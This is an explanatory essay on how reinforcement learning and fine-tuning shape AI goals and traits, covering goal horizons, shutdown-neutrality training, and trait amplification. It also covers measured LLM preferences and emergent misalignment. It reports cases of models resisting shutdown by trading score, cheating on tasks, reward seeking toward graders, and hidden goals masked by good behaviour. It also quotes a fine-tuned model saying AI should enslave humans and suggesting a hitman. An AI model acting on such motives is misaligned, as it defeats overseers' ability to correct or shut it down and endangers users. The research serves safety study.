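It is unclear whether training on small quantities would leave an agent caring a lot or very little about much larger ones. The delivery agent never delivered more than ten parcels in a shift during training, so its training doesn't determine how much it would value delivering 1,000. If the value it places on parcels grows in proportion to their number, 1,000 are worth 100 times as much to it as ten, and it might flatten a park to deliver them. If the value levels off, the extra 990 could be worth almost nothing to it. Neither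 case requires a rule that mentions a limit on parcels.

Some developers will want goals with a long reach. Carlsmith imagines a company that rewards a model in the short term for decisions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. If the company judges those decisions well, a model that really pursues long-term profit could earn the most reward. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect broad goals if developers train models directly on long projects, such as scientific research. In both cases, the goals would have a long reach because of what the developers chose to reward.

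### What could keep a goal short

An agent that wants to deliver as many parcels as possible over all time will sometimes deliver fewer now. Suppose it can spend 40 moves clearing a blocked street, which will allow five extra deliveries tomorrow. It then delivers eight parcels today instead of ten, so an update based on today's reward makes clearing the street less likely. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. The model would score badly, and training would push against whatever led it to write the letter.

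Developers can train against longer-term goals by offering the agent more coins later in exchange for fewer now and penalising it when it accepts. But if nothing the agent does today affects tomorrow, a longer-term goal doesn't reduce its reward, so training doesn't select against it. The method also becomes less reliable once the agent understands that it is in training, because it might refuse the later coins to keep developers from changing its goal.

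Carlsmith describes another way training could lengthen a goal. A model that wants something to happen after training ends has a reason to score well during training, since this may protect its goal from being changed. If a model's short-term goal earns less than the maximum reward, giving it a longer-term one could therefore raise its score. But gradient descent makes small changes, and a slightly longer time horizon might not give the model this reason to score well. Carlsmith compares this to a person who mostly wants to spend time with family. No tiny change to the strengths of their synapses seems likely to turn them into someone who plans for the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule the process out, because intuitions about what many small changes can achieve are often wrong.

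The argument also assumes that the network has a goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann say a network plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. A delivery agent might instead have habits, such as turning left at the fountain and stopping at green doors. It would deliver parcels in the next city if the streets looked similar, but it wouldn't act today to help parcels arrive there. Carlsmith expects even quite advanced systems to rely partly on habits like these, as people do when they take a cookie while walking past the jar.

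A system might later reflect on its habits and combine them into an explicit long-term goal, as some people have done through moral philosophy. But Carlsmith points out that many people never reflect like this, and those who do often still choose short-term goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann think planning will become more common anyway, because it uses limited data efficiently and helps with long tasks.

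Habits can also reflect the timescale of training. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studied agents that work through a computer's command line and learn from a teacher's recorded work. Agents trained on short stretches of those recordings gave up too early, while agents trained on the longest stretches kept going for too long. The agents had learned roughly how long to persist at a task, but this isn't evidence about what they would value after it ended.

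A model's design or the concepts in its goal may also limit the goal's reach from the start. PlaNet, a planning agent that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe, predicts the results of different action sequences over a fixed number of steps and estimates their reward. Its planning leaves out anything beyond those steps, whatever its learned estimate of reward would favour. Carlsmith notes that a model could care about giving honest answers without caring about what those answers cause. Its goal would stay within the episode even if it didn't include a time limit.

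This last possibility undermines the 79% figure, which assumes that the network starts with a general concept of delivered parcels and has to add restrictions to it. If the network's existing feature instead detects "this robot is handing over a parcel", then the goal limited to this robot's deliveries is simpler, and a goal that also covers other robots' deliveries in other cities takes extra bits. We can't say which goal is simpler without knowing which concept the network learned.

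### When a short-sighted agent acts for later gains

Developers can also be wrong about how far into the future their training rewards results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Their agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating cost it half a point immediately but raised its next reward by a full point:

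| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count, to zero, so the agent should have defected every time.

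Agents trained with REINFORCE alone, a basic policy gradient method, almost never learned to cooperate. They often did when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents at once. At regular intervals, population-based training replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%, judged by their latest reward. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements.

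This happened even when the method compared the agents after every move. An agent that usually cooperates has probably just done so, which makes its current reward higher. A habitual cooperator earns 0 and a habitual defector earns −0.5, so the method copies the cooperator even though it compares only current rewards. The researchers also tried a second layer of REINFORCE, which produced cooperation only when it optimised the total reward over more than one move. Optimising reward over several moves can therefore favour cooperation, and so can the correlation between an agent's successive moves.

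Without any population, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, led the agent to cooperate about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually took the action with the higher estimate but acted at random 10% of the time. Suppose it favours cooperation for one long period and defection for another of equal length. Each action then mostly follows the same action in the previous round. The average reward is about −0.1 for cooperating and −0.4 for defecting, so cooperation looks better. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would have been −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

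Krueger and colleagues also found a partial remedy called context swapping. The agents rotate through several copies of the game, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next agent to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary REINFORCE, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten agents and comparisons after every move.

They then simulated a news site whose recommender learned to predict which articles users would click. The articles it promoted also changed what users liked and which users came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Context swapping didn't work well here. The larger changes appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, so weaker recommenders may not have been able to benefit from changing their users.

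These experiments show that later results can influence training even when developers set the algorithm to ignore them. Suppose a company trains 20 delivery agents in separate towns and repeatedly copies those that did best on their latest shift. It may select agents that clear streets for the next day, although each agent's own updates count only that day's parcels. Carlsmith draws a similar lesson, and warns that the period developers call an episode may be shorter than the period training rewards. The experiments don't test the argument from missing restrictions. In the policy gradient version of the game, the policy was a single number, the probability of defecting, so it couldn't represent a goal with or without a time limit.

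### Training an agent to be neutral about duration

Even when run length isn't part of the reward function, ordinary reinforcement learning often indirectly rewards an agent for making its run shorter or longer. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 is worth 0.60 if it comes after ten turns and 0.36 if it comes after 20. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a length tax, because adding a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward. In its experiments, discounting made agents' runs shorter at all three levels of difficulty. Training can also favour longer runs if they give the agent time to collect more reward.

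The reward that Thornley and colleagues used to create preferential gaps works against preferences for longer and for shorter runs alike. Their agents moved around a small grid for four steps, or eight if they pressed a button that delayed shutdown. The best available coin was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Each agent played a series of rounds in the same grid and couldn't tell which round it was in. The reward for a coin was

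λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, i is the number of the round, k is the number of possible lengths, and n is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series. The constant λ was 0.9.

Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same. The other factor rewards variety. If the agent chose long runs in the first two rounds, a third long run multiplies its reward for that round by 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. The agent can't alternate on purpose, since all the rounds look the same to it. Its best policy is therefore to choose each length half the time and collect the best coin for that length.

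The researchers trained ten agents this way and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the coin's value, for 131,072 rounds each. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing both equally often. The ordinary agents averaged 0.199, the score of an agent that chooses one length about 97% of the time. The agents with the special reward averaged 0.995. Both groups collected most of the coin value available for the lengths they chose, 94% and 90% respectively.

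The ordinary agents learned to press the button because the longer run offered a better coin, so their preference for long runs isn't evidence that goals extend past what training rewards. But nothing in the ordinary reward favours an even split either. If both lengths had earned the same reward, training could have left a slight preference for long runs, as with the blue streets. The special reward penalises any such preference.

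The lengths didn't have to give exactly the same reward for this to work. In another grid, the researchers stopped dividing by m and varied one coin's value while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated the experiment with neural networks, using two common reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained the agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The ordinary agents scored 0.000 for neutrality with both algorithms, while the agents trained with the special reward scored 0.747 and 0.769. Their neutrality therefore carried over to new grids, though not completely.

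On the test grids, the neutral agents also collected 74% of the coin value available for their chosen lengths, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random reduced overfitting. This measure doesn't penalise an agent for choosing a short run with few coins, so the neutral agents may not have collected more coins in total.

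All this is meant to make agents easier to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that agents might resist shutdown because a longer run would let them gain more later, and that a neutral agent lacks this motive. In the real world, however, an agent's actions only change the chances of an early shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that, under some further conditions, an agent without preferences between runs of different lengths won't give anything up to change those chances.

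*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later version of the experiments, tested this prediction on two language models, Qwen and Llama, with about eight billion parameters each. Before fine-tuning, Qwen gave long runs an average probability of 99.5% and Llama 78.9%. Fine-tuning on 2,048 prompts brought these to 48.7% and 50.2% on new kinds of task, and both models still chose the best option for each length.

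The researchers then let the models give up some of their score to make an early shutdown less likely, a choice the fine-tuning had never involved. Suppose a model scores 2 if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late, with equal chances of each. It can instead accept scores of 1 and 9 in return for a 90% chance of a late shutdown. This raises its expected score from 6 to 8.2 but lowers its actual score whether it shuts down early or late, so a neutral agent would refuse. On prompts with this structure, the average probability of accepting the trade fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

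Training for neutrality affected a kind of choice it hadn't covered, but it didn't make the models fully neutral. When influencing shutdown left its score unchanged for every run length, Qwen was close to indifferent, as the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown in that case, and even when doing so improved its score for every length. Its training had rewarded an even split between long and short runs, and on these new prompts it behaved as though it preferred to leave the time of shutdown alone.

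## What reinforcement learning does to traits the reward ignores

The special reward in those experiments encouraged an even split between short and long runs. Under ordinary rewards, which don't do this, common reinforcement learning methods in theory tend to make the split between equally good options more uneven rather than leave it unchanged.

Suppose the delivery agent can take a blue street to a customer, take an equally quick grey one, or get lost. Early in training, it takes the blue street 30% of the time, takes the grey one 20% of the time, and gets lost the other 50%. Either street earns a reward of 1 and getting lost earns 0, so the street's colour doesn't affect the reward.

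### Why the more common choice gains

In a July 2026 post, Geodesic, a group that studies AI alignment, analysed choices like this with a simple model. The agent has a number called a logit, z, for each action, and it takes action i with probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A policy gradient step changes each logit by

Δz_i = η p_i (r_i − r̄),

where η is the learning rate, r_i is the action's reward and r̄ is the agent's average reward. The difference in brackets is the action's advantage. With a learning rate of 1, the first step looks like this:

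| | Blue street | Grey street | Getting lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Advantage | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in logit | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Probability after | 36% | 23% | 41% |

The two streets have the same advantage, but the agent takes the blue one more often, so blue gets the larger update. The ratio of blue to grey rises from 1.50 to 1.50 × e^0.05, or about 1.58, and the next step raises it again. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that with very small steps, the ratio between two equally good best options keeps rising if they start out unequal and some worse option exists.

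The gains shrink as the agent improves, because when both streets earn 1, their advantage equals the share of trips that end with the agent lost. If training takes very small steps until only 1% of trips fail, the agent takes the blue street 82% of the time and the grey one 17%. A further step with a learning rate of 1 would then raise the ratio of blue to grey by less than 1%, compared with 5% at the start. By this point the agent's mild preference for blue has become a strong one, but you couldn't tell from the number of parcels it delivers.

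This result depends on the update rule. If each logit rose by the advantage alone, without the factor p_i, blue and grey would gain equally and the ratio would stay at 1.50. Geodesic leaves open how well its conclusions hold for other ways of representing a policy. In a language model, training on one response also changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this case, in which a response's growth depends on its own probability and on a sum over other responses, weighted by their probabilities. A common style could therefore gain probability from the many similar responses that share it.

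### How chance picks a winner

Real training estimates the update from a limited number of attempts. Suppose the agent makes four trips, taking the grey street on two and getting lost on the other two. The average reward is 0.5, so grey's logit rises by half of 0.5, or 0.25, while blue's doesn't change. The ratio of blue to grey falls from 1.50 to 1.17. With groups of four trips, grey initially gains on blue in about a quarter of the steps. A few such steps early in training can put grey ahead, and from then on grey tends to gain.

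Geodesic simulated runs in which the two good actions started out equally likely. The runs ended with very different splits between the two actions, though the splits varied less when each step used more samples and a lower learning rate. Two delivery agents with the same starting weights and the same reward could therefore come to prefer different colours.

An action's early frequency can outweigh its reward for a while. In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest attempts at a task earned 0.8 on average and cheating earned 1. When cheating started rare, the agent first learned to do the task honestly and moved to cheating only after much more training. When updates were estimated from small samples, some runs cheated early by chance and kept cheating, even from starting points where exact updates led to honesty.

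Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found a similar effect in small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opened a chest, but after the key had failed twice it was better to switch to a hammer. When the pretraining games included this switch in at most 1 of every 232 such decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. Reinforcement learning cut the models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

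Where the switch was more common, most runs learned it either for all nine tested rules or for none. Half of the runs learned it when about 35 groups of attempts were expected to include at least one win by switching. A larger training budget can therefore let a run learn an action that would be too rare to learn with a smaller one. Of 20 runs given four or eight times the original budget, 15 learned a switch that no run had learned at the original budget.

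The models often favored the other tool even though the hammer was the better choice. A trait with no reward advantage has even less to help it become common if it starts out rare. But when the models already tried both tools often enough, training moved them towards the better one, even where that meant giving up the familiar one. Under those conditions, even a small difference in reward can determine which option an agent comes to prefer.

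### Two motives behind the same behaviour

The same arithmetic applies when the options are motives. Suppose the delivery agent is guided by parcels on 30% of trips, by door lights on 20%, and by nothing useful on 50%. Parcels and lights lead to the same deliveries and earn the same reward. Training until 1% of trips fail would leave the agent guided by parcels on 82% of trips and by lights on 17%. Swapping the starting shares of parcels and lights would swap the final shares, and the record of deliveries during training would be the same.

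Geodesic's version has an aligned motive and a misaligned one that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. The simulated runs behaved the same in training whichever motive was more common at the start, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations. Geodesic presents this as an illustration and says it isn't proof that language models work this way.

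Two motives may also earn slightly different rewards. A model that behaves well only to protect a hidden goal may occasionally act on that goal during training and lose reward. Geodesic suggests that an honest motive could then win out even if it started out much less common. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that there is more cause for concern, because many motives can produce the same well-rewarded actions. It proposes influencing which motives a model tries out during training, but calls the evidence for this suggestive, since no experiment has cleanly separated the effect of motives from the effect of actions.

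Barzdukas and colleagues built a mixture of this kind into the language model Gemma 3 1B by fine-tuning it to answer as one of two characters. Alice correctly answered questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refused those labeled "Distribution: B", while Bob did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

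The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The reward never depended on B questions, but the model learned to refuse them because Alice, the character who scored well, refused them. Bob refused every A question and received no reward, so this experiment shows a better-rewarded policy replacing a worse-rewarded one. It doesn't test whether the more common of two equally rewarded policies becomes even more common, which the researchers showed only mathematically.

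### Traits that accompany success

Alice's refusals are an example of what Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call a hitchhiker trait. They describe how such traits spread with an equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a response shows it, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when responses that show the trait gain more than average. In the first step above, ω is 1.21 for blue trips, which make up 30% of trips. The covariance is 0.3 × 1.21 − 0.3 = 0.063, which matches blue's rise from 30% to about 36%.

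The equation holds for any update, as long as the trait's scoring method stays the same. It can account for a change between two points in training but can't forecast the rest of the run. The experiments are more informative about which traits change.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user suggesting an answer to each question. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, they had almost no influence by the end. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so following it gave the model no advantage.

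The researchers also tracked 15 internal features of a larger Qwen model during 20 steps of training on maths problems. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally became less active. Five features with almost no initial correlation with correctness stayed near their starting levels, apart from some temporary changes.

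These five features are evidence that neutral traits can stay stable, at least in a short training run. That may not contradict Geodesic's model. In the street example, only successful trips had a colour. If the lost trips also begin on blue or grey streets, in the same proportion of three to two, training raises blue successes faster than grey ones, but it also lowers blue failures faster. After the first step, blue's share of all trips has risen only from 60% to 60.1%. The imbalance builds up later, once most trips succeed. Soubki and colleagues also used a small penalty for moving away from the original model, which may have kept the neutral features from changing.

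Reinforcement learning on mathematics tends to push language models towards one dominant style of output that their pretraining data already contained. Models of different sizes can settle on different styles after training on the same data. This looks like amplification of existing styles, though differences in reward may explain part of it, since a style may work better for one model than for another. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related collapse. When a Qwen model's few initial successes on difficult maths problems came from a handful of those problems, ordinary reinforcement learning made the model collapse towards those successes.

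A trait can also spread because it helps a little in many different tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* explores one such pressure with a toy model in which a language model can learn a separate skill for each task, or learn to reason about what the grader will reward. Training on one task can make reasoning about the grader more common on others. If that reasoning helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the separate skills do, it becomes more likely to dominate as the number of tasks grows. The post includes a warning against taking the details of the model too seriously.

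The evidence on real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each what its grader liked and what some other authority liked. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

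### Training on a model's own outputs

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues found much less amplification in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave language models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about human nature, then trained a series of models, each on text the previous one had written. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly faded or held steady, and with enough data one trait persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat replies, traits grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.

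Suppose an agent takes blue streets on 60% of its trips, and a new agent learns to copy a random sample of those trips. On average, about 60% of the sampled trips will use blue streets. Unlike policy gradients, this process never compares good trips with bad ones, so nothing systematically favours blue. The share of blue still varies by chance, typically by about 1.5 percentage points in a sample of 1,000 trips and about 9 in a sample of 30.

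That fits the few cases of growth that Roe and colleagues report. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40. The trait almost disappeared by the sixth round when the first model was trained on 26 examples instead. Growth under supervised fine-tuning usually came with less coherent writing, and one model's replies became little more than strings of lucky emojis.

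A different method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), did reliably strengthen some traits. DPO trains a model to prefer one response to another. In each round, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, and training continued from the previous round's weights. Optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew over the rounds, sometimes to an extreme. When each round started again from the original model, this growth mostly disappeared.

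But this version of DPO in effect rewards the trait, because it prefers the latest model's responses, and the latest model has more of the trait than the original. The supervised experiments have no reward. So neither kind of experiment tests the case in Geodesic's model, where a reward for something else makes the more common of two equally good options even more common. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model to solve a task while showing some irrelevant trait in a chosen share of its attempts, then check whether reinforcement learning on the task changes that share. Geodesic suggests this experiment for future work.

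### What keeps a model near its start

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the original one. The policy that scores best overall is then

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β),

where π₀ is the original policy and r(a) is the reward for action a. The exponential is the same for equally rewarded actions, so they keep their original ratio. With β = 0.2, the delivery agent would take the blue street 59.6% of the time and the grey street 39.7%, and get lost 0.7% of the time. Blue and grey are back at three to two. If training fully optimises this objective, the penalty cancels the amplification, though a short run may stop before it gets there.

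The penalty preserves ratios only among equally rewarded responses. A trait that is more common in successes than in failures still becomes more common as the failures disappear. The penalty also compares outputs on training prompts, so it can't distinguish two motives that produce the same outputs there. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that the penalty may reduce capability and that training may circumvent it. Its effect also depends on which model developers measure the distance from. Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments penalised distance from the model at the start of each round, so a trait could shift a little further every round.

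Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning is limited in how far it moves the agent, because it can only reinforce actions that the agent sometimes takes. Consistent with this, Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a solution close to the original policy. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit, since its examples can come from anywhere. For example, training on the routes of a teacher who always takes grey streets can make the delivery agent do the same.

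In the street example, three agents that each succeed on 99% of trips can differ in their KL divergence from the starting policy. The divergence is 0.64 for an agent that keeps the original three-to-two ratio of blue to grey streets, and 0.76 for the agent that policy gradients produce, which takes blue streets on 82% of trips and grey streets on 17%. It is 1.54 for the grey-street teacher, which takes only grey streets when it succeeds. Reinforcement learning therefore ends much closer to the starting policy than the teacher does, yet it more than triples the ratio of blue to grey.

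Changes in the weights are harder to interpret. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, an informal survey, argues that reinforcement learning changes weights in a qualitatively different way than pretraining and supervised fine-tuning do. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a rank-1 part of each weight change accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning. A rank-1 matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces a single direction in its output. But a simple change can still be large, and side effects on unrewarded traits could come from that part of the change or from the rest.

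Longer training may also make a model's final traits depend less on its starting ones. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a model's character can drift unpredictably when reinforcement learning uses as much computing power as pretraining, on very different data. Soubki and colleagues saw neutral features stay near their starting levels, but only over 20 steps, which is a poor guide to training on that scale.

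## What pretrained language models bring to matters their fine-tuning never touched

Starting traits matter even more when the network is a pretrained language model. Suppose the developers control the delivery robot with a model that has learned to predict a large share of the text on the internet. To predict that text, the model had to learn what conservationists, loggers, poets and property developers tend to write about old trees. So it begins its delivery training with many conflicting attitudes to oaks, each linked to the kind of person who holds it, whereas the simple linear agent could begin with a weight near zero on them.

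The attitude that guides the robot may depend on the character the model is playing. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the persona selection model, a theory that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. That character has attitudes toward far more things than its fine-tuning covers.

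If the finished agent cuts down oaks whenever it can, it may have inherited that preference from the pretrained model or learned it during the delivery training. Or the model may have already known how a tree-hater behaves, but rarely behaved like one until fine-tuning made that character more likely. To check, researchers can prompt the model to play a tree-hater before fine-tuning. If the prompt alone produces the behaviour, fine-tuning didn't have to teach it.

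### Rankings of hypothetical outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or some AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. It is unlikely that fine-tuning had covered many of these. Each question offered two outcomes and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and fitted the answers with the formula

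P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of its utility from one answer to the next, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses the better one 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. A model that chose at random between the options in every pair would produce a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. The rankings also applied to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, where the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

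More capable models also had more similar rankings, even when they came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the companies pretrain on much the same text. If so, many of these preferences existed before fine-tuning. But developers had already fine-tuned these chat models, often in similar ways, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

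Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N people from each country, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A ratio this large can come from a fairly weak preference. Suppose a is 0.2 for two countries and b is 0.46 higher for the second. Saving one person from the second country then has the same utility as saving ten from the first, because 0.2 × ln(10) ≈ 0.46. Yet with the variances above, the model would favour the second country only 68% of the time when choosing between equal numbers of people.

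### How much depends on the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparisons on GPT-4o using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. When a five-point scale added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

Choosing the neutral option could mean that the model only has tie-breaking preferences, like a delivery agent that takes the blue street when both streets are equally long. It could also mean that fine-tuning taught the model to call all lives equal, and the neutral option let it do so. In that case, the older ranking still affects choices that don't look like questions about equality. Changing the rating scale can't show which explanation is right.

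Mazeika and colleagues found that even strong models choosing between two outcomes sometimes picked the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome came first. They averaged the answers over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predicted new choices better. They concluded that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always picking the same letter. Averaging removes the bias towards a letter, but it can't show how often the model would have declined to choose.

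Evidence is mixed on whether models' preferences stay the same when questions are reworded. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and buried the questions in long software logs. The rankings from GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same. But *Randomness, Not Representation* found that models' answers to survey questions changed when the options appeared in reverse order or when the model had to reply with a number instead of words, often by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found inconsistencies in moral preferences that a single phrasing would have missed. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. Some models' answers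 shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others barely changed.

These findings are compatible if models have a few strong preferences and many weak ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal" or "depends". Between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. They then ranked the values for each model using only its non-neutral answers. This ranking predicted the model's forced choices in detailed dilemmas much better than a ranking from forced comparisons did. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to about zero or below.

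*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that newer models give much more stable answers to questions about risk and are also more risk-neutral. It suggests that these models increasingly calculate the expected value of each option, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. If so, some of the added stability comes from applying one rule to every topic rather than from having firmer attitudes to each.

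### Preferences with work attached

A model can say that one outcome is better without having to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The penalty for such a question was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to choosing it over an otherwise similar question about 14% of the time.

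In another test, models chose between professional tasks from nine industries. They favoured scientific and technical work and put real estate last, though they agreed with one another less than they did about questions. Wang and colleagues see no obvious reason in the training for the dislike of real estate, and note that developers often reward models for doing tedious work. These look like preferences about things that training never rewarded. But outsiders can't inspect most of the training data, and all the models had been fine-tuned, so the preferences could have come from pretraining or fine-tuning.

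A preference that appears in one kind of test may have little effect elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers have to test the link between measured preferences and behaviour instead of assuming it. It cites a study in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

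Fine-tuning can create a preference that extends to new cases. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes an open model that researchers fine-tuned to have a chosen level of risk aversion. The model then showed almost exactly that level when choosing from menus it had never seen. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new pairs of outcomes rose from 73% to 91%. The model already agreed with most of the assembly's choices before this training, and fine-tuning changed a minority of its answers.

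### When bad code leads to bad advice

In these two experiments, the new choices were of the same kind as the training choices, but fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on entirely different subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

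Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. Training on insecure code didn't have this effect when the user in the data had asked for such code, for instance to teach a class, so the researchers suspect that it depends on the intentions the assistant seems to have.

A rough calculation shows how this could work if each training example is treated as evidence about who is writing. Suppose the odds before fine-tuning are 999 to 1 that the writer is a careful assistant rather than a malicious one. The careful assistant puts a flaw in 1% of its programs, and the malicious one in 80%. One flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 80, and two multiply them by 6,400, which makes the malicious character about 86% likely. The programs contain nothing about husbands or world government,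 but the malicious character already has attitudes to both. If the user had asked for the flaws, both characters would have supplied them, and the odds would have stayed the same.

The real model saw 6,000 such programs and still gave acceptable answers to most of the unrelated questions, so the calculation leaves a lot out. Fine-tuning can also teach a narrow habit of putting flaws in code, which is compatible with any character. Once that habit accounts for the training data, fine-tuning puts little pressure on the model to change in other ways.

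Another of Betley and colleagues' experiments suggests that fine-tuning brings this character out rather than creating it. They instructed GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and had it continue sequences of numbers, which it often did with numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences, after which it gave misaligned answers to questions in ordinary language. The instruction had already elicited the evil character before the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning only had to make it more common.

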